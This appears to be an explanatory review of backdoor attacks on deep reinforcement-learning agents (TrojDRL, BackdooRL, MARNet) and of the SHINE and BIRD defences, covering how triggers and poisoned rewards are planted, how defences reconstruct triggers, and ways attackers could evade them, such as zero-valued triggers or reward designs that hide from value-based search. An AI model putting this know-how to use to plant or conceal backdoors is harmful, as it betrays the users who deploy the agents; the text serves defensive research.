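# Do backdoor defences for deep reinforcement learning work across attack types and training algorithms?

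## Backdoored agents and what it means for a defence to generalise

A backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The agent performs about as well as one without a backdoor until the trigger appears, and then it starts to fail. Many users download a finished agent or pay someone else to train one, and whoever trained it may have planted a backdoor. Since 2022 several research groups have published defences that detect such backdoors or make them harmless. Some groups present their method as general, so that a user could apply it without knowing which attack to expect. How far the evidence supports them depends on what "general" means, and the published tests of generality cover rather different things.

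### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step $t$, the environment gives the agent a state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions move the paddle, and the reward comes from the points. In many tasks the agent receives only a partial view of the state, called an observation.

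The policy, $\pi$, is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected total reward,

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

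Many training algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates future reward. $V(s)$ estimates the total reward from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ estimates that total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice in that state. Actor-critic algorithms train a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic) together. They use the critic to estimate advantages and update the actor to make high-advantage actions more likely.

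Three algorithms recur in the literature on backdoor defences. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves a policy in small steps by limiting how much each update gains from moving the action probabilities away from the previous policy. QMIX trains a team of agents, each of which estimates the values of its own actions from its partial view, and a mixing network combines those estimates with the full state into one value for the team (*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). COMA also trains a team, but adjusts each agent's policy directly, using a central value function that takes the full state as input. Both QMIX and COMA use the full state only during training, and afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

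### What makes a policy backdoored

The simplest description comes from Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*. A backdoored policy behaves like two policies in one. If the trigger has appeared, a policy that tries to fail picks the actions, and if not, a policy that tries to win picks them.

Anyone who read a program with the branch written out would notice it, but a neural network with the same behaviour shows only weights. Wang and colleagues therefore assume a buyer who can spot odd program structure but cannot find a backdoor in a network's parameters.

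Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, define the same thing through reward. Let $\pi^*$ be a normally trained policy, $\tilde\pi$ the backdoored one, $\mathcal{E}$ the clean environment and $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ the poisoned environment, meaning the same task with the trigger present. Write $R(\pi, \mathcal{E})$ for the expected total reward of a policy in an environment. The attacker wants

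$$|R(\pi^*,\mathcal{E}) - R(\tilde\pi,\mathcal{E})| < \epsilon_1$$

and, subject to that, the largest possible gap $R(\pi^*,\mathcal{E}) - R(\tilde\pi,\tilde{\mathcal{E}})$. The definition adds a condition on the honest policy:

$$|R(\pi^*,\mathcal{E}) - R(\pi^*,\tilde{\mathcal{E}})| < \epsilon_2.$$

The backdoored policy scores normally without the trigger and badly with it, while an honest policy scores about the same either way. The condition on the honest policy is necessary because ordinary neural-network policies are brittle. The experiments in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cut a StarCraft team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% by perturbing a single agent's observations, even though the team had no backdoor. A defender who finds an input that makes an agent fail has therefore not necessarily found a backdoor.

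A buyer who tests an agent by running many games and checking its scores is unlikely to detect a backdoor, because a backdoored agent plays normally without the trigger. In Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues counted how many states passed, from a random starting point, until the agent lost a life. With no trigger, their three backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 states on average and a normal agent lasted 613. The standard deviations ran from 364 to 549, so these figures do not distinguish the backdoored agents from the normal one. With the trigger present, the backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26 states and the normal one 723. Twenty states is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, so a triggered agent tends to miss one of the next balls. More test games would not help the buyer, since the attacker chooses the trigger and ordinary play is unlikely to contain it.

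### The three attacks on which most defences were built

TrojDRL, the attack in that Breakout experiment, is the standard patch attack. Its trigger is a 3 by 3 block of pixels in the upper left corner of the newest frame, and Kiourti and colleagues demonstrated it in six Atari games. The trigger makes the agent take one fixed action in the targeted form, which it did 99% to 100% of the time in their tests, and act at random in the untargeted form. The patch changes only the agent's input. The ball and paddle stay where they were, and the next state depends on the game's actual state and the agent's move. *BIRD*, a defence by Chen, Guo and colleagues that later work often uses as a baseline, explicitly assumes this. Removing the patch from the input would therefore give the agent a correct picture of the game again.

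BackdooRL, the attack of Wang and colleagues, targets contests between two simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Run to Goal, which has an ant version and a humanoid version, two agents race for opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a runner, and in Sumo each agent tries to make the other fall. The trigger is something the opponent does, which in the main experiments is standing still for a while. This changes the true state of the game, so the victim's observation changes without anyone editing its input. Wang and colleagues compare this to traffic, where an attacker can drive a car into the view of a self-driving car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear. Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, make the same distinction and argue that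 acting in the world is more practical for an attacker, although most published attacks assume free access to the victim's observations.

Opponent-action attacks are hard to defend against for two reasons. There is no clean observation to restore, because a motionless opponent is really part of the game, and a filter that hid it would give the agent a false view. The victim's network also has a memory, so the agent can keep failing after the opponent starts moving again, at time steps that may no longer contain the trigger.

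The effect is large, though less consistent than in Atari. Triggered victims won between 9.9% and 23.8% of games, depending on the contest. Without the trigger, their win rate was within about one percentage point of a normal agent's in three of the four contests. In Sumo, it was 28.1%, against 35.5% for a normal agent, over 1,000 simulated games. Someone with a normal agent for comparison could notice that gap, but a buyer who outsourced the training usually doesn't have one. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the victim lost only 20.8% of its games when triggered, compared with 52.2% when untriggered, because 69.3% of the triggered games ended in ties. "Failure" there means not winning, and a defence's results would look different if ties earned credit.

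The third attack, MARNet (Yanjiao Chen, Zhicong Zheng and Xueluan Gong, 2022), targets teams of cooperating units in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of small battles against the computer. Its trigger is a texture in what the units observe. As with TrojDRL, the trigger changes the perceived state but not the true state, but the units' bad moves then make the whole team do worse in the battle. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe this design as typical of earlier team attacks, most of which rely on instant visual triggers and put a backdoor in every agent.

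Several defence papers trained their own MARNet victims, and the results differ even though the victims share that name. The table gives win rates before any defence, as reported by Chen, Guo and colleagues, by Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *SHINE*, and by Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *BehaviorGuard*.

| Test by | QMIX, clean | QMIX, poisoned | COMA, clean | COMA, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
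| Chen and colleagues | 74.4% | 6.5% | 93.0% | 1.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 99.6% | 19.6% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | 99.1% | 21.9% | 95.1% | 35.7% |

In one study, a COMA team attacked with MARNet almost never wins, while in another it still wins most of its battles. Part of the reason is probably how often the trigger appears. Chen and colleagues show it at every state, while Yuan and colleagues show it with some probability at each step, which they regard as closer to real operation. Two defences that both work against MARNet may therefore have passed tests of quite different severity.

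Later attacks differ from all three designs. Some spread the trigger over several time steps, some keep the tampered training rewards within the normal range, and others use triggers that look like normal scenery.

### Three things "generalisable" can mean

The narrowest claim is that a defence tolerates variation within one attack family, for example when the trigger is still a patch but its shape, size or frequency changes. Yuan and colleagues tested eight such variations in the Atari game Pong, changing the trigger's shape (a block, a cross or an equals sign), its size (from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5) and how often it appeared. Chen and colleagues did something similar in Space Invaders with circles, triangles and patches up to 7 by 7. These tests are worth running because a defence that worked only for square patches would be of little use, but they don't show whether it works against other kinds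 of trigger, such as an opponent standing still.

Even this modest kind of generality can fail. Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification that searches for a small input pattern able to push a network towards one particular output. It recovered something close to the true patch on a targeted Breakout agent, but found nothing useful on an untargeted agent with the same kind of patch, because the untargeted trigger leads to a range of outputs.

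A stronger claim is that a defence also works against a different family of attacks, such as those that use opponents' moves instead of patches, or those that involve teams of agents. Most readers will take "generalise" to mean this, as do Chen and colleagues when they call their method "applicable to all kinds of existing attacks". Some methods cannot even be run on another family. Yuan and colleagues compared their defence with three methods from image classification, including Neural Cleanse, and could not run any of the three on opponent-action attacks.

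The remaining claim is that a defence works regardless of how the agent was trained. A defence may work on agents from one training algorithm and fail on agents from another, or depend on one kind of network. Any method that reads a value function faces this risk, because algorithms produce different value functions. QMIX produces a separate estimate for each agent, while COMA produces a central estimate for the team. Yuan and colleagues therefore analysed each agent's estimate and merged the results for QMIX, and analysed the central estimate for COMA. In both cases, they then retrained the agents with the original algorithm instead of the PPO-based procedure they used elsewhere. This adaptation is sensible, but a user whose agents came from some other algorithm would have to work out a similar one, and the published results do not show how well it would work.

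The attack family and the training nearly always change together. The original TrojDRL agents were trained with an actor-critic algorithm, read screen images and chose among a few discrete actions. BackdooRL's victims are networks with memory that control joints continuously and read a list of numbers in which fixed positions describe the opponent. MARNet's victims are trained with QMIX or COMA. A defence that succeeds against all three has worked under three different sets of conditions, which has some value. But if it does worse on one, we can't tell whether the trigger, the algorithm, the network or the game is responsible. The comparison of QMIX with COMA under MARNet comes closest to isolating the algorithm, but Yuan and colleagues used a different StarCraft map for each.

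A defence is applicable to an attack if its inputs exist and its steps can be carried out, but it might still need new settings for each attack or agent before it works. For example, the defence of Chen and colleagues resets some of the network's neurons, and they chose how many, between 10 and 30, separately for each policy by watching the first few rounds of retraining. Whether that counts against generality depends on what information the choice requires. A user can make the same choice if it requires only the agent and the clean game, but not if it requires scores under the true trigger, which only the experimenter who planted it knows. Chen and colleagues also provide stricter evidence of generality, since they used one fixed detection threshold in all nine of their main attack scenarios. An even stricter test would freeze every setting and then try the defence on an attack that played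 no part in its design or tuning.

### The recovery ratio

Comparing defences across families needs a common scale, because Atari scores run to hundreds or thousands of points and the multi-agent tests report win rates. The recovery ratio provides one:

$$\text{recovery ratio} = \frac{\text{defended score} - \text{poisoned score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{poisoned score}}.$$

The clean and poisoned scores are the undefended agent's scores without and with the trigger. The defended score is the agent's score after treatment, with the trigger present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 400 without the trigger and 50 with it, and that a defence raises the triggered score to 330. The ratio is (330 − 50) / (400 − 50) = 280 / 350 = 0.8, so the defence has undone four fifths of the damage. Zero means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. A value above 1 means the defended agent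 scores higher than the original did without the trigger, for instance because retraining also improved its ordinary play. A negative value means the defence lowered the triggered score further. Yu and colleagues report a normalised score of this type as the "mitigation rate", where 1 means clean-level performance.

The ratio is sensitive to small errors when the attack is weak. If the clean win rate is 50%, the poisoned rate 40% and the defended rate 48%, the ratio is again 0.8. But the attack lowered the win rate by only ten points, so an error of two points in the defended rate would shift the ratio by 0.2. In the MARNet results for COMA, a one-point error in the defended win rate moves the ratio by about 0.01 in Chen and colleagues' setting, where the attack lowered the win rate by 91.7 points, and by about 0.03 in Yuan and colleagues' setting, where the drop was 34.3 points.

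The ratio also doesn't measure harm to ordinary play. In the Atari example, treatment could have lowered the agent's score in the clean environment from 400 to 335 as a side effect, and the ratio would still be 0.8. Scores in the clean environment therefore have to be reported with the ratio.

### Two meanings of shielding

Yuan and colleagues use "shielding" to mean retraining, which changes the suspect agent's weights until the trigger no longer has its effect. The retrained agent then runs by itself. In the older usage from safe reinforcement learning, a shield is a monitor that runs alongside the agent and overrides actions it classifies as unsafe, without changing the agent's network. Yu and colleagues place their defence in this older tradition, which they trace to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues on safe reinforcement learning via shielding.

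Both meanings cover ways of making a suspect agent safe to run, one by retraining it and the other by monitoring it. Retraining takes computing time once, and a tester can examine the finished policy like any other. A monitor avoids this computation but leaves the backdoor in the network, so it protects the user only if it reacts in time whenever the trigger appears. It can also raise false alarms and replace good moves with worse ones, so the clean-environment score matters as much for a monitor as for a retrained agent.

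## SHINE: finding the trigger by explaining lost games, then retraining

Many backdoor defences require a clean environment, a copy of the task that the attacker cannot touch. Yuan and colleagues doubt that most users have one. In their example, the buyer of a self-driving policy would need a realistic simulator of roads and traffic. A specialist company would probably have to build it, and once it was released, attackers could use it too. SHINE, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, therefore uses only the environment in which the agent already runs. A trigger may appear there at any time, and the user doesn't know whether one exists or what it looks like.

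The user does have a record of games that the agent lost. If a backdoor caused the losses, explaining them well should reveal the trigger. SHINE looks for the time steps that decided each lost game, and then for the features of the state that drove the agent's actions at those steps. It treats these features as the trigger and retrains the agent to play properly when they are present.

### Finding the steps that decided a loss

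The user runs the agent and records each game's states, actions and total reward as a trajectory. In their main Pong experiment, Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories, 100 of which were failures. They rank the steps within each game using an explanation method from *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021).

EDGE is a separate model that learns to predict the final reward of a game from its states and actions. It doesn't need the agent's network. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, turns each state and action into a list of numbers $h_t$ and the whole game into another list $e$. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, converts these into a single number $f_t$ for each step. It takes account of similar steps and also of similar games. The predicted reward is a weighted sum,

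$$\hat y = \sum_t w_t f_t,$$

and the steps with the largest weights $w_t$ count as the important ones. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model uses sums of the same kind to predict the probability of each result.

Standard EDGE uses one set of weights for all games. But a trigger can appear early in one game and late in another, so for SHINE, Yuan and colleagues compute the weights separately for each game from $h_t$ and $e$.

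Guo and colleagues checked EDGE by replaying recorded games up to the steps it had marked as important, taking random actions there, and then letting the agent finish. If those steps mattered, the result should change a lot. By this measure, EDGE did better than the alternatives in Pong and in two MuJoCo games. They ran this check with the common weights, though, so it is only indirect evidence for the game-specific weights in SHINE.

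The step that lost a game may also differ from the step at which the trigger appeared. Guo and colleagues show a lost Pong game in which the highlighted steps are the last few, where the agent misses the ball. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also illustrates EDGE with a lost game of Pong, describes EDGE's output as a set of important time steps. That output does not link any step to a cause. A backdoor might have sent the paddle the wrong way somewhat earlier, but SHINE's next stage can detect the patch only if it is on screen at enough of the highlighted steps.

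Selecting steps made a large difference. When Yuan and colleagues skipped this in Pong and searched all the states, the retrained agent scored 0.109 with the trigger present, compared with 0.728 for the full method.

### From important steps to a trigger

The next stage looks for the part of the state that made the agent act as it did. Let $D$ be the set of states and actions at the highlighted steps of the failed games. Yuan and colleagues learn a mask $m$ with one entry, 0 or 1, for each feature of the state (for each pixel, in Atari). Multiplying a state by the mask, written $s \odot m$, blanks out the features with a 0 and keeps the others. The aim is to blank out as much as possible while the agent still takes its original action:

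$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in D}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\theta}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s\odot m)\big] - \lambda R(\theta).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the probability that entry $j$ of the mask is 1. The penalty $R$ grows as the mask keeps more features, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so during learning SHINE replaces each entry with a smooth approximation between 0 and 1.

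In a targeted patch attack, the patch alone should be enough to produce the agent's bad move, even with the ball and both paddles blanked out. The smallest mask that preserves the action would then keep only the patch. If the agent misjudged the ball instead, its action depends on the ball and the paddle, so the mask has to keep those features. This reasoning fits untargeted attacks less well, where the patch leads to random actions.

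To get the trigger $T$ of a patch attack, Yuan and colleagues average the selected features over the highlighted steps. They discard $T$ if it covers too much of the state, for example more than 5% of the features. For an opponent-action attack, they find a continuous stretch of important steps in each game and average the selected features at each position in the stretch. This gives a short sequence of average states that represents the opponent's trigger moves. In MuJoCo, fixed entries in the state describe the opponent, so a mask can pick out the opponent's behaviour without any change to the method.

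### Retraining under two limits

Retraining has to improve the agent's play when the trigger is present without worsening it when the trigger is absent. SHINE has no clean environment to train in, so it classifies each state as poisoned if the masked part of the state is close enough to $T$, and as clean otherwise.

The limits on retraining use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Let $\pi$ be the original policy and $\hat\pi$ the retrained one. SHINE solves

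$$\max_{\hat\pi}\; L_\pi(\hat\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|\hat s))\big]\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s))\big]\le\epsilon,$$

where $\hat s$ ranges over all states in the poisoned environment and $s$ over the clean ones. $L_\pi(\hat\pi)$ estimates the new policy's total reward in the poisoned environment from the old policy's advantages. This estimate is only accurate for policies close to the old one, which is why there is a limit over all states. The limit over clean states protects ordinary play. PPO carries out the updates, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ by default.

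The setting of $\epsilon$ matters more than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe SHINE as insensitive to small changes in it. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.05 in Pong left the poisoned score fairly high, at 0.714, but cut the clean score from 0.734 to 0.333. A user without a clean environment could not directly notice this drop.

The whole procedure took about 17 hours on a single graphics card, 12 of them for finding the trigger.

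### What the two guarantees cover

Yuan and colleagues prove that retraining does not make the agent worse in the poisoned environment. Write $\hat\eta$ for expected total reward there. A known result on policy updates gives

$$\hat\eta(\hat\pi) \ge L_\pi(\hat\pi) - C\max_{\hat s}\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|\hat s)).$$

If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side is exactly $\hat\eta(\pi)$, so maximising it produces a policy that scores at least $\hat\eta(\pi)$. This is a weak guarantee for a backdoored agent, since an agent that kept its backdoor would also satisfy it. The proof also uses the largest divergence over all states, whereas the algorithm limits only the average.

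They also bound the change in ordinary play:

$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\hat\pi)|\le C\max_s \mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s)).$$

The bound cannot hold in this form for a fixed $C$. Take a one-step game with two actions, worth 1 and 0, and an agent that picks each half the time. If retraining raises the probability of the better action to 0.55, the expected reward changes by 0.05 and the divergence is about 0.005, so $C$ must be at least about 10. If retraining raises it only to 0.505, the reward changes by 0.005 but the divergence is about 0.00005, so $C$ must be at least about 100. Smaller changes require even larger values. A bound with the square root of the divergence does hold, so a small enough divergence on clean states still keeps ordinary play close to what it was. But this guarantee is weaker than the printed formula implies, and Yuan and colleagues don't calculate $C$ for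 any game.

Both results are guarantees about the backdoor only if SHINE has found the right trigger and sorted the states correctly. If $T$ is wrong and many poisoned states end up in the clean set, the limit on clean states keeps the agent close to its original behaviour in those poisoned states, which is the behaviour that retraining was supposed to remove. The agent might get no worse, as guaranteed, and still have its backdoor. The bound on ordinary play would also be unreliable, because the algorithm would be measuring the divergence on the wrong states.

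The argument for improvement applies to PPO-style updates, and Yuan and colleagues give no separate proof for the QMIX and COMA updates they use on the StarCraft teams.

### Assumptions about the attack

SHINE assumes a single backdoor, because it learns one mask and one trigger from all the failed games. It also assumes that a patch keeps its shape and place. If the patch moved, no single mask would cover it, and averaging the states would blur it. The size filter further assumes that the patch is small. The StarCraft triggers tested covered 5% of the state, which is also the paper's example figure for the filter, so these tests do not show what happens with larger triggers.

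For SHINE to work, the attack must also cause visible failure. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attack that doesn't greatly reduce the agent's reward is unsuccessful, so defending against it isn't very valuable. This is reasonable for games, where the reward captures nearly everything that matters, but less convincing for a delivery robot whose backdoor makes it take a detour of a few seconds past a particular building. The robot's reward would barely change, so EDGE would have no failure to explain.

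SHINE can learn from failures only after a backdoor has caused them. Yuan and colleagues call it a "postmortem" defence but say it needs few examples. With only 20 failed games and 180 successful ones, it raised the poisoned score in Pong to 0.698. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, object that SHINE can't interrupt a backdoor during a game because it needs a complete episode to identify suspicious steps.

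### Results on the three attacks

Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE against TrojDRL in three Atari games, MARNet in StarCraft and BackdooRL in three MuJoCo contests. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and averaged scores over 1,000 games. The last two columns of the table show recovery ratios calculated from the published averages.

| Test | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, after SHINE | Ratio, SHINE | Ratio, direct retraining |
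|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.680 | −0.010 | 0.728 | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 22.33 | 16.40 | 28.63 | 2.06 | 0.67 |
| Space Invaders | 685.3 | 108.3 | 832.9 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 99.6% | 19.6% | 99.1% | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 96.3% | 62.0% | 92.3% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.8% | 17.9% | 48.2% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 29.3% | 10.4% | 32.4% | 1.16 | 0.70 |
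| Run to Goal (ants) | 52.0% | 16.2% | 52.4% | 1.01 | 0.60 |

On these figures, SHINE undid most or all of the damage in every test. In the clean environment, no agent's performance fell by more than 0.4 percentage points, and several agents improved. The opponent-action results are the most impressive, because the image-classification baselines could not run in those tests.

In Atari, competing defences came closer to SHINE than the paper's phrase "limited efficacy" suggests. STRIP, an image-classification defence that flags suspicious inputs, reached ratios of 0.92 in Pong, 1.00 in Breakout and 0.99 in Space Invaders. It did worse in StarCraft, with 0.82 for QMIX and 0.60 for COMA, and lowered the teams' clean win rates by 12 and 16 points. An earlier defence for reinforcement learning, which filters the agent's observations, scored only 2.5 in Breakout when Yuan and colleagues ran it.

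The researchers also measured how closely each restored trigger matched the true one. Their fidelity score combines the proportion of the restored trigger that belongs to the true one with the proportion of the true trigger that the method recovered. A perfect match scores 1. SHINE scored at least 0.997 in the Atari games, 0.936 in StarCraft and between 0.930 and 0.981 in the MuJoCo contests.

Yuan and colleagues attribute SHINE's better scores to its higher fidelity, but their results support that explanation only loosely, since a good match with the true trigger apparently doesn't determine how well the agent plays after retraining. FeatureRE, another of the image-classification methods, reached a fidelity of 0.936 in Pong, yet after the same retraining procedure its agent scored just 0.124 with the trigger present, a recovery ratio of 0.19. SHINE's fidelity in You Shall Not Pass was slightly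 lower than that, but its recovery ratio was 0.95. The two games use different kinds of trigger, which limits the comparison, but there is a similar mismatch within Pong. SHINE restored a 4 by 4 block with a fidelity of 0.998 and the agent then scored 0.548, whereas for a 6 by 6 block the fidelity was 0.959 and the score 0.712.

### Ratios above 1 and the effect of extra training

The ratio of 2.06 in Breakout combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect of extra training. Yuan and colleagues also applied SHINE to normal agents, which gives a way to separate the two. With the trigger present in Breakout, the normal agent's score rose from 19.50 to 24.99, a gain of 5.49 points with no backdoor to remove. The backdoored agent gained 12.23 points. If extra training helped both agents equally, it accounts for about 45% of the backdoored agent's gain, and the remaining 6.74 points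 give a ratio of 1.14. That assumption is a guess, since a weaker agent may have more to learn.

A further problem with the Breakout test is that the patch hurt the normal agent more than the backdoored one. Before treatment, the normal agent scored 27.50 without the patch and lost 8 points with it, while the backdoored agent lost only 5.93. Under the definition by Kiourti and colleagues, a policy without a backdoor should score about the same with and without the trigger. Much of what SHINE repaired in Breakout may therefore have been ordinary sensitivity to an unfamiliar patch. The normal agent's score without the patch fell slightly during retraining, from 27.50 to 26.27, which also suggests that it was learning to cope with the patch more than to play better.

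In the other seven tests, the normal agents scored nearly the same with and without the trigger, and SHINE changed their scores very little. In Space Invaders, for example, the normal agent's score with the trigger present went from 835.6 to 838.2 after SHINE. The ratio of 1.26 there arose instead because the backdoored agent played poorly even in the clean game, scoring 685.3 compared with the normal agent's 836.4, and retraining brought it up to the normal level.

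One can allow for this by replacing the backdoored agent's clean score in the formula with the normal agent's. The ratio then drops from 2.06 to 1.10 in Breakout and from 1.26 to 1.00 in Space Invaders. Across all eight tests, the ratios range from 0.87, in Sumo, to 1.10. By this measure, the treated agents play roughly as well as agents that never had a backdoor, which is probably a fairer picture of SHINE's published performance.

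### Direct retraining as a baseline

The simplest alternative to SHINE is to continue training the agent in the poisoned environment with PPO, without looking for a trigger or protecting clean behaviour. Bad moves reduce the agent's reward, so ordinary training might remove the backdoor by itself. Yuan and colleagues call this direct retraining, and it takes as much computing as SHINE's retraining stage.

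Direct retraining, which skips the search for the trigger, works rather well in some tests, recovering 92% of the loss in Space Invaders and nearly 80% in both StarCraft tests. For the COMA team, the final win rates were 88.9% for direct retraining and 92.3% for SHINE, so finding the trigger added 3.4 percentage points. Without this baseline, a defence paper could credit its trigger search with gains that come mainly from further training.

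The gap is much wider in You Shall Not Pass, where direct retraining recovered 31% of the loss, and in Pong, where it recovered only 6%. Direct retraining also harmed ordinary play in some games, lowering the clean score in Pong from 0.680 to 0.286 and the clean win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 49.8% to 38.4%. SHINE's limit on clean states seems to help prevent this harm.

The Pong result is hard to interpret, though. When Yuan and colleagues switched to the untargeted version of TrojDRL, direct retraining scored 0.412 with the trigger present and SHINE scored 0.530. Changing only the form of the attack thus shrank SHINE's lead from 0.696 to 0.118. They don't report the untreated agent's score for the untargeted attack, so readers can't calculate recovery ratios for it. It is also unclear whether a longer or better-tuned PPO run would have closed the gap in the targeted case.

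### Variations in the trigger

Besides the eight variations in their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues tested the same three trigger shapes at four sizes, up to 6 by 6, again only in Pong. With these triggers present, the agents scored between −0.091 and 0.035 undefended and between 0.548 and 0.818 after SHINE. Scores clearly improved in every case, but the best and worst results after SHINE differ by 0.27, which is large given that the main backdoored agent scores 0.68 without a trigger.

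SHINE also worked when the trigger appeared more or less often, including at only 10% of steps. A trigger at every step is harder in one respect, because SHINE then has no clean states to use and must approximate them by masking out the suspected trigger. When Yuan and colleagues tested this in Pong and Breakout, both agents did better with the trigger present than they had in the main experiment, but the Breakout agent's clean score fell from 22.33 before treatment to 20.38.

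SHINE masks features by setting them to zero, so an attacker who knows this could choose a trigger made of zero-valued pixels, which masking would leave unchanged. The paper proposes filling the masked area with average pixel values instead, blurred if necessary. In Pong this gave scores of about 0.73, as good as in the main experiment, but the defender in this test already knew about the problem and had prepared for it.

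An attack with a moving trigger would be a harder test for SHINE, because it would break the assumption that the trigger stays in one place. Yuan and colleagues tried to train such a backdoor in Pong but did not succeed. Even after careful tuning, the trigger lowered the agent's score by 30.3% in the targeted version and 1.2% in the untargeted one. They suggest that SHINE could learn a separate mask for each state and slide the suspected trigger across the screen to find matches, but they had no strong attack to test this on. Their experiment shows that this particular attack was difficult to build, but it provides very little evidence of how SHINE would perform against a stronger one.

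### Attempts to reproduce SHINE

Other groups have since used SHINE as a baseline, with mixed results. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) report that it restored TrojDRL agents in the same three Atari games but failed in all three against a backdoor added after training. In Pong, where scores usually range from −21 to 21, treated agents averaged 20.9 with the TrojDRL backdoor and −20.4 with the one added after training. Yu and colleagues agree that SHINE recovers patch triggers accurately, but found that it has difficulty with the more complex sequences of moves used as triggers in competitive games. This conflicts with the high fidelity that Yuan and colleagues report for their own opponent-action tests, where the opponent only stood still.

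Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, could not reproduce SHINE's published Atari performance despite "considerable effort". They ran its official Atari code and exchanged several emails with its first author about the experimental settings. They had wanted to compare their own defence with SHINE, but compared it with two other methods instead. Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly.

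It's hard to tell how serious this is because Chen, Chin and colleagues give no scores. Their agents may have fallen slightly short or hardly recovered at all. They also tested only Atari games, so their result doesn't bear directly on the StarCraft or MuJoCo results. Vyas and colleagues reported success against the same attack on the same games, which counts against the idea that the method simply doesn't work.

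Small differences in set-up could affect SHINE in several ways. Without step selection, the Pong score falls to 0.109, so a poorly fitted EDGE model could ruin the stages that follow. A looser KL limit halves the clean score. Yuan and colleagues also stop each game after 2,000 steps, which changes the scale of the Breakout scores and the length of the trajectories that EDGE has to explain. Any of these could explain the failure, and the published accounts don't show which one does. Anyone who wants to rely on SHINE should first check that it removes a known backdoor they have planted in their own agent.

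## BIRD: recovering the trigger from the agent's own value estimates

SHINE can begin only after a backdoor has made the agent lose some games. BIRD, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, is meant for a buyer who wants to check an agent before using it. The buyer has no record of failures and has never seen the trigger, but has a clean environment, the agent's policy and value networks, and enough computing power to retrain an agent, though not to train one from scratch. Wenbo Guo and Dawn Song worked on BIRD, SHINE and the BackdooRL attack, so the original tests of the two defences included no opponent-action attack from an entirely separate team.

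BIRD uses the agent's value estimates to reconstruct a suspected trigger, checks whether that trigger harms the agent, and retrains the agent if it does. The check and the retraining both depend on the reconstruction.

### Why the value network might reveal the trigger

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by giving the agent extra reward during training for taking a bad action when the trigger is present. The value network learns from the same rewards, so it should overestimate the value of states that contain the trigger.

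Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state is worth 10 points and the bad move leads to a position worth 4. If the attacker adds a bonus of 8 for making the bad move when a patch is on the screen, the value network learns to estimate the state with the patch at about 12, ignoring discounting, while its real value falls to 4. Chen and colleagues search for a change to the input that raises the estimate, then check whether the real score falls.

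However, a backdoor can work without this overrating, because the agent only has to prefer the bad move to its other moves when it sees the trigger. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes TrojDRL as combining a bonus for the bad move with an equal penalty for any other move. If both are 5 in the example, the bad move is worth 9 and the good move 5, so the agent makes the bad move. But the triggered state is now worth 9, less than the 10 it was worth without the patch, so a search for high values would miss the trigger.

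The premise is therefore most likely to hold in games where a single bad move does little harm. Breakout is probably one of these. Rathbun and colleagues found it by far the easiest of seven environments to poison, and they suggest this is because individual actions there have little effect. Where one mistake can end the game, the bonus has to be much larger before the value network overestimates the trigger's value.

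### Searching for a small, dense patch

Let $\Delta$ be a change to the state, with one entry for each pixel. In simplified notation, Chen and colleagues solve

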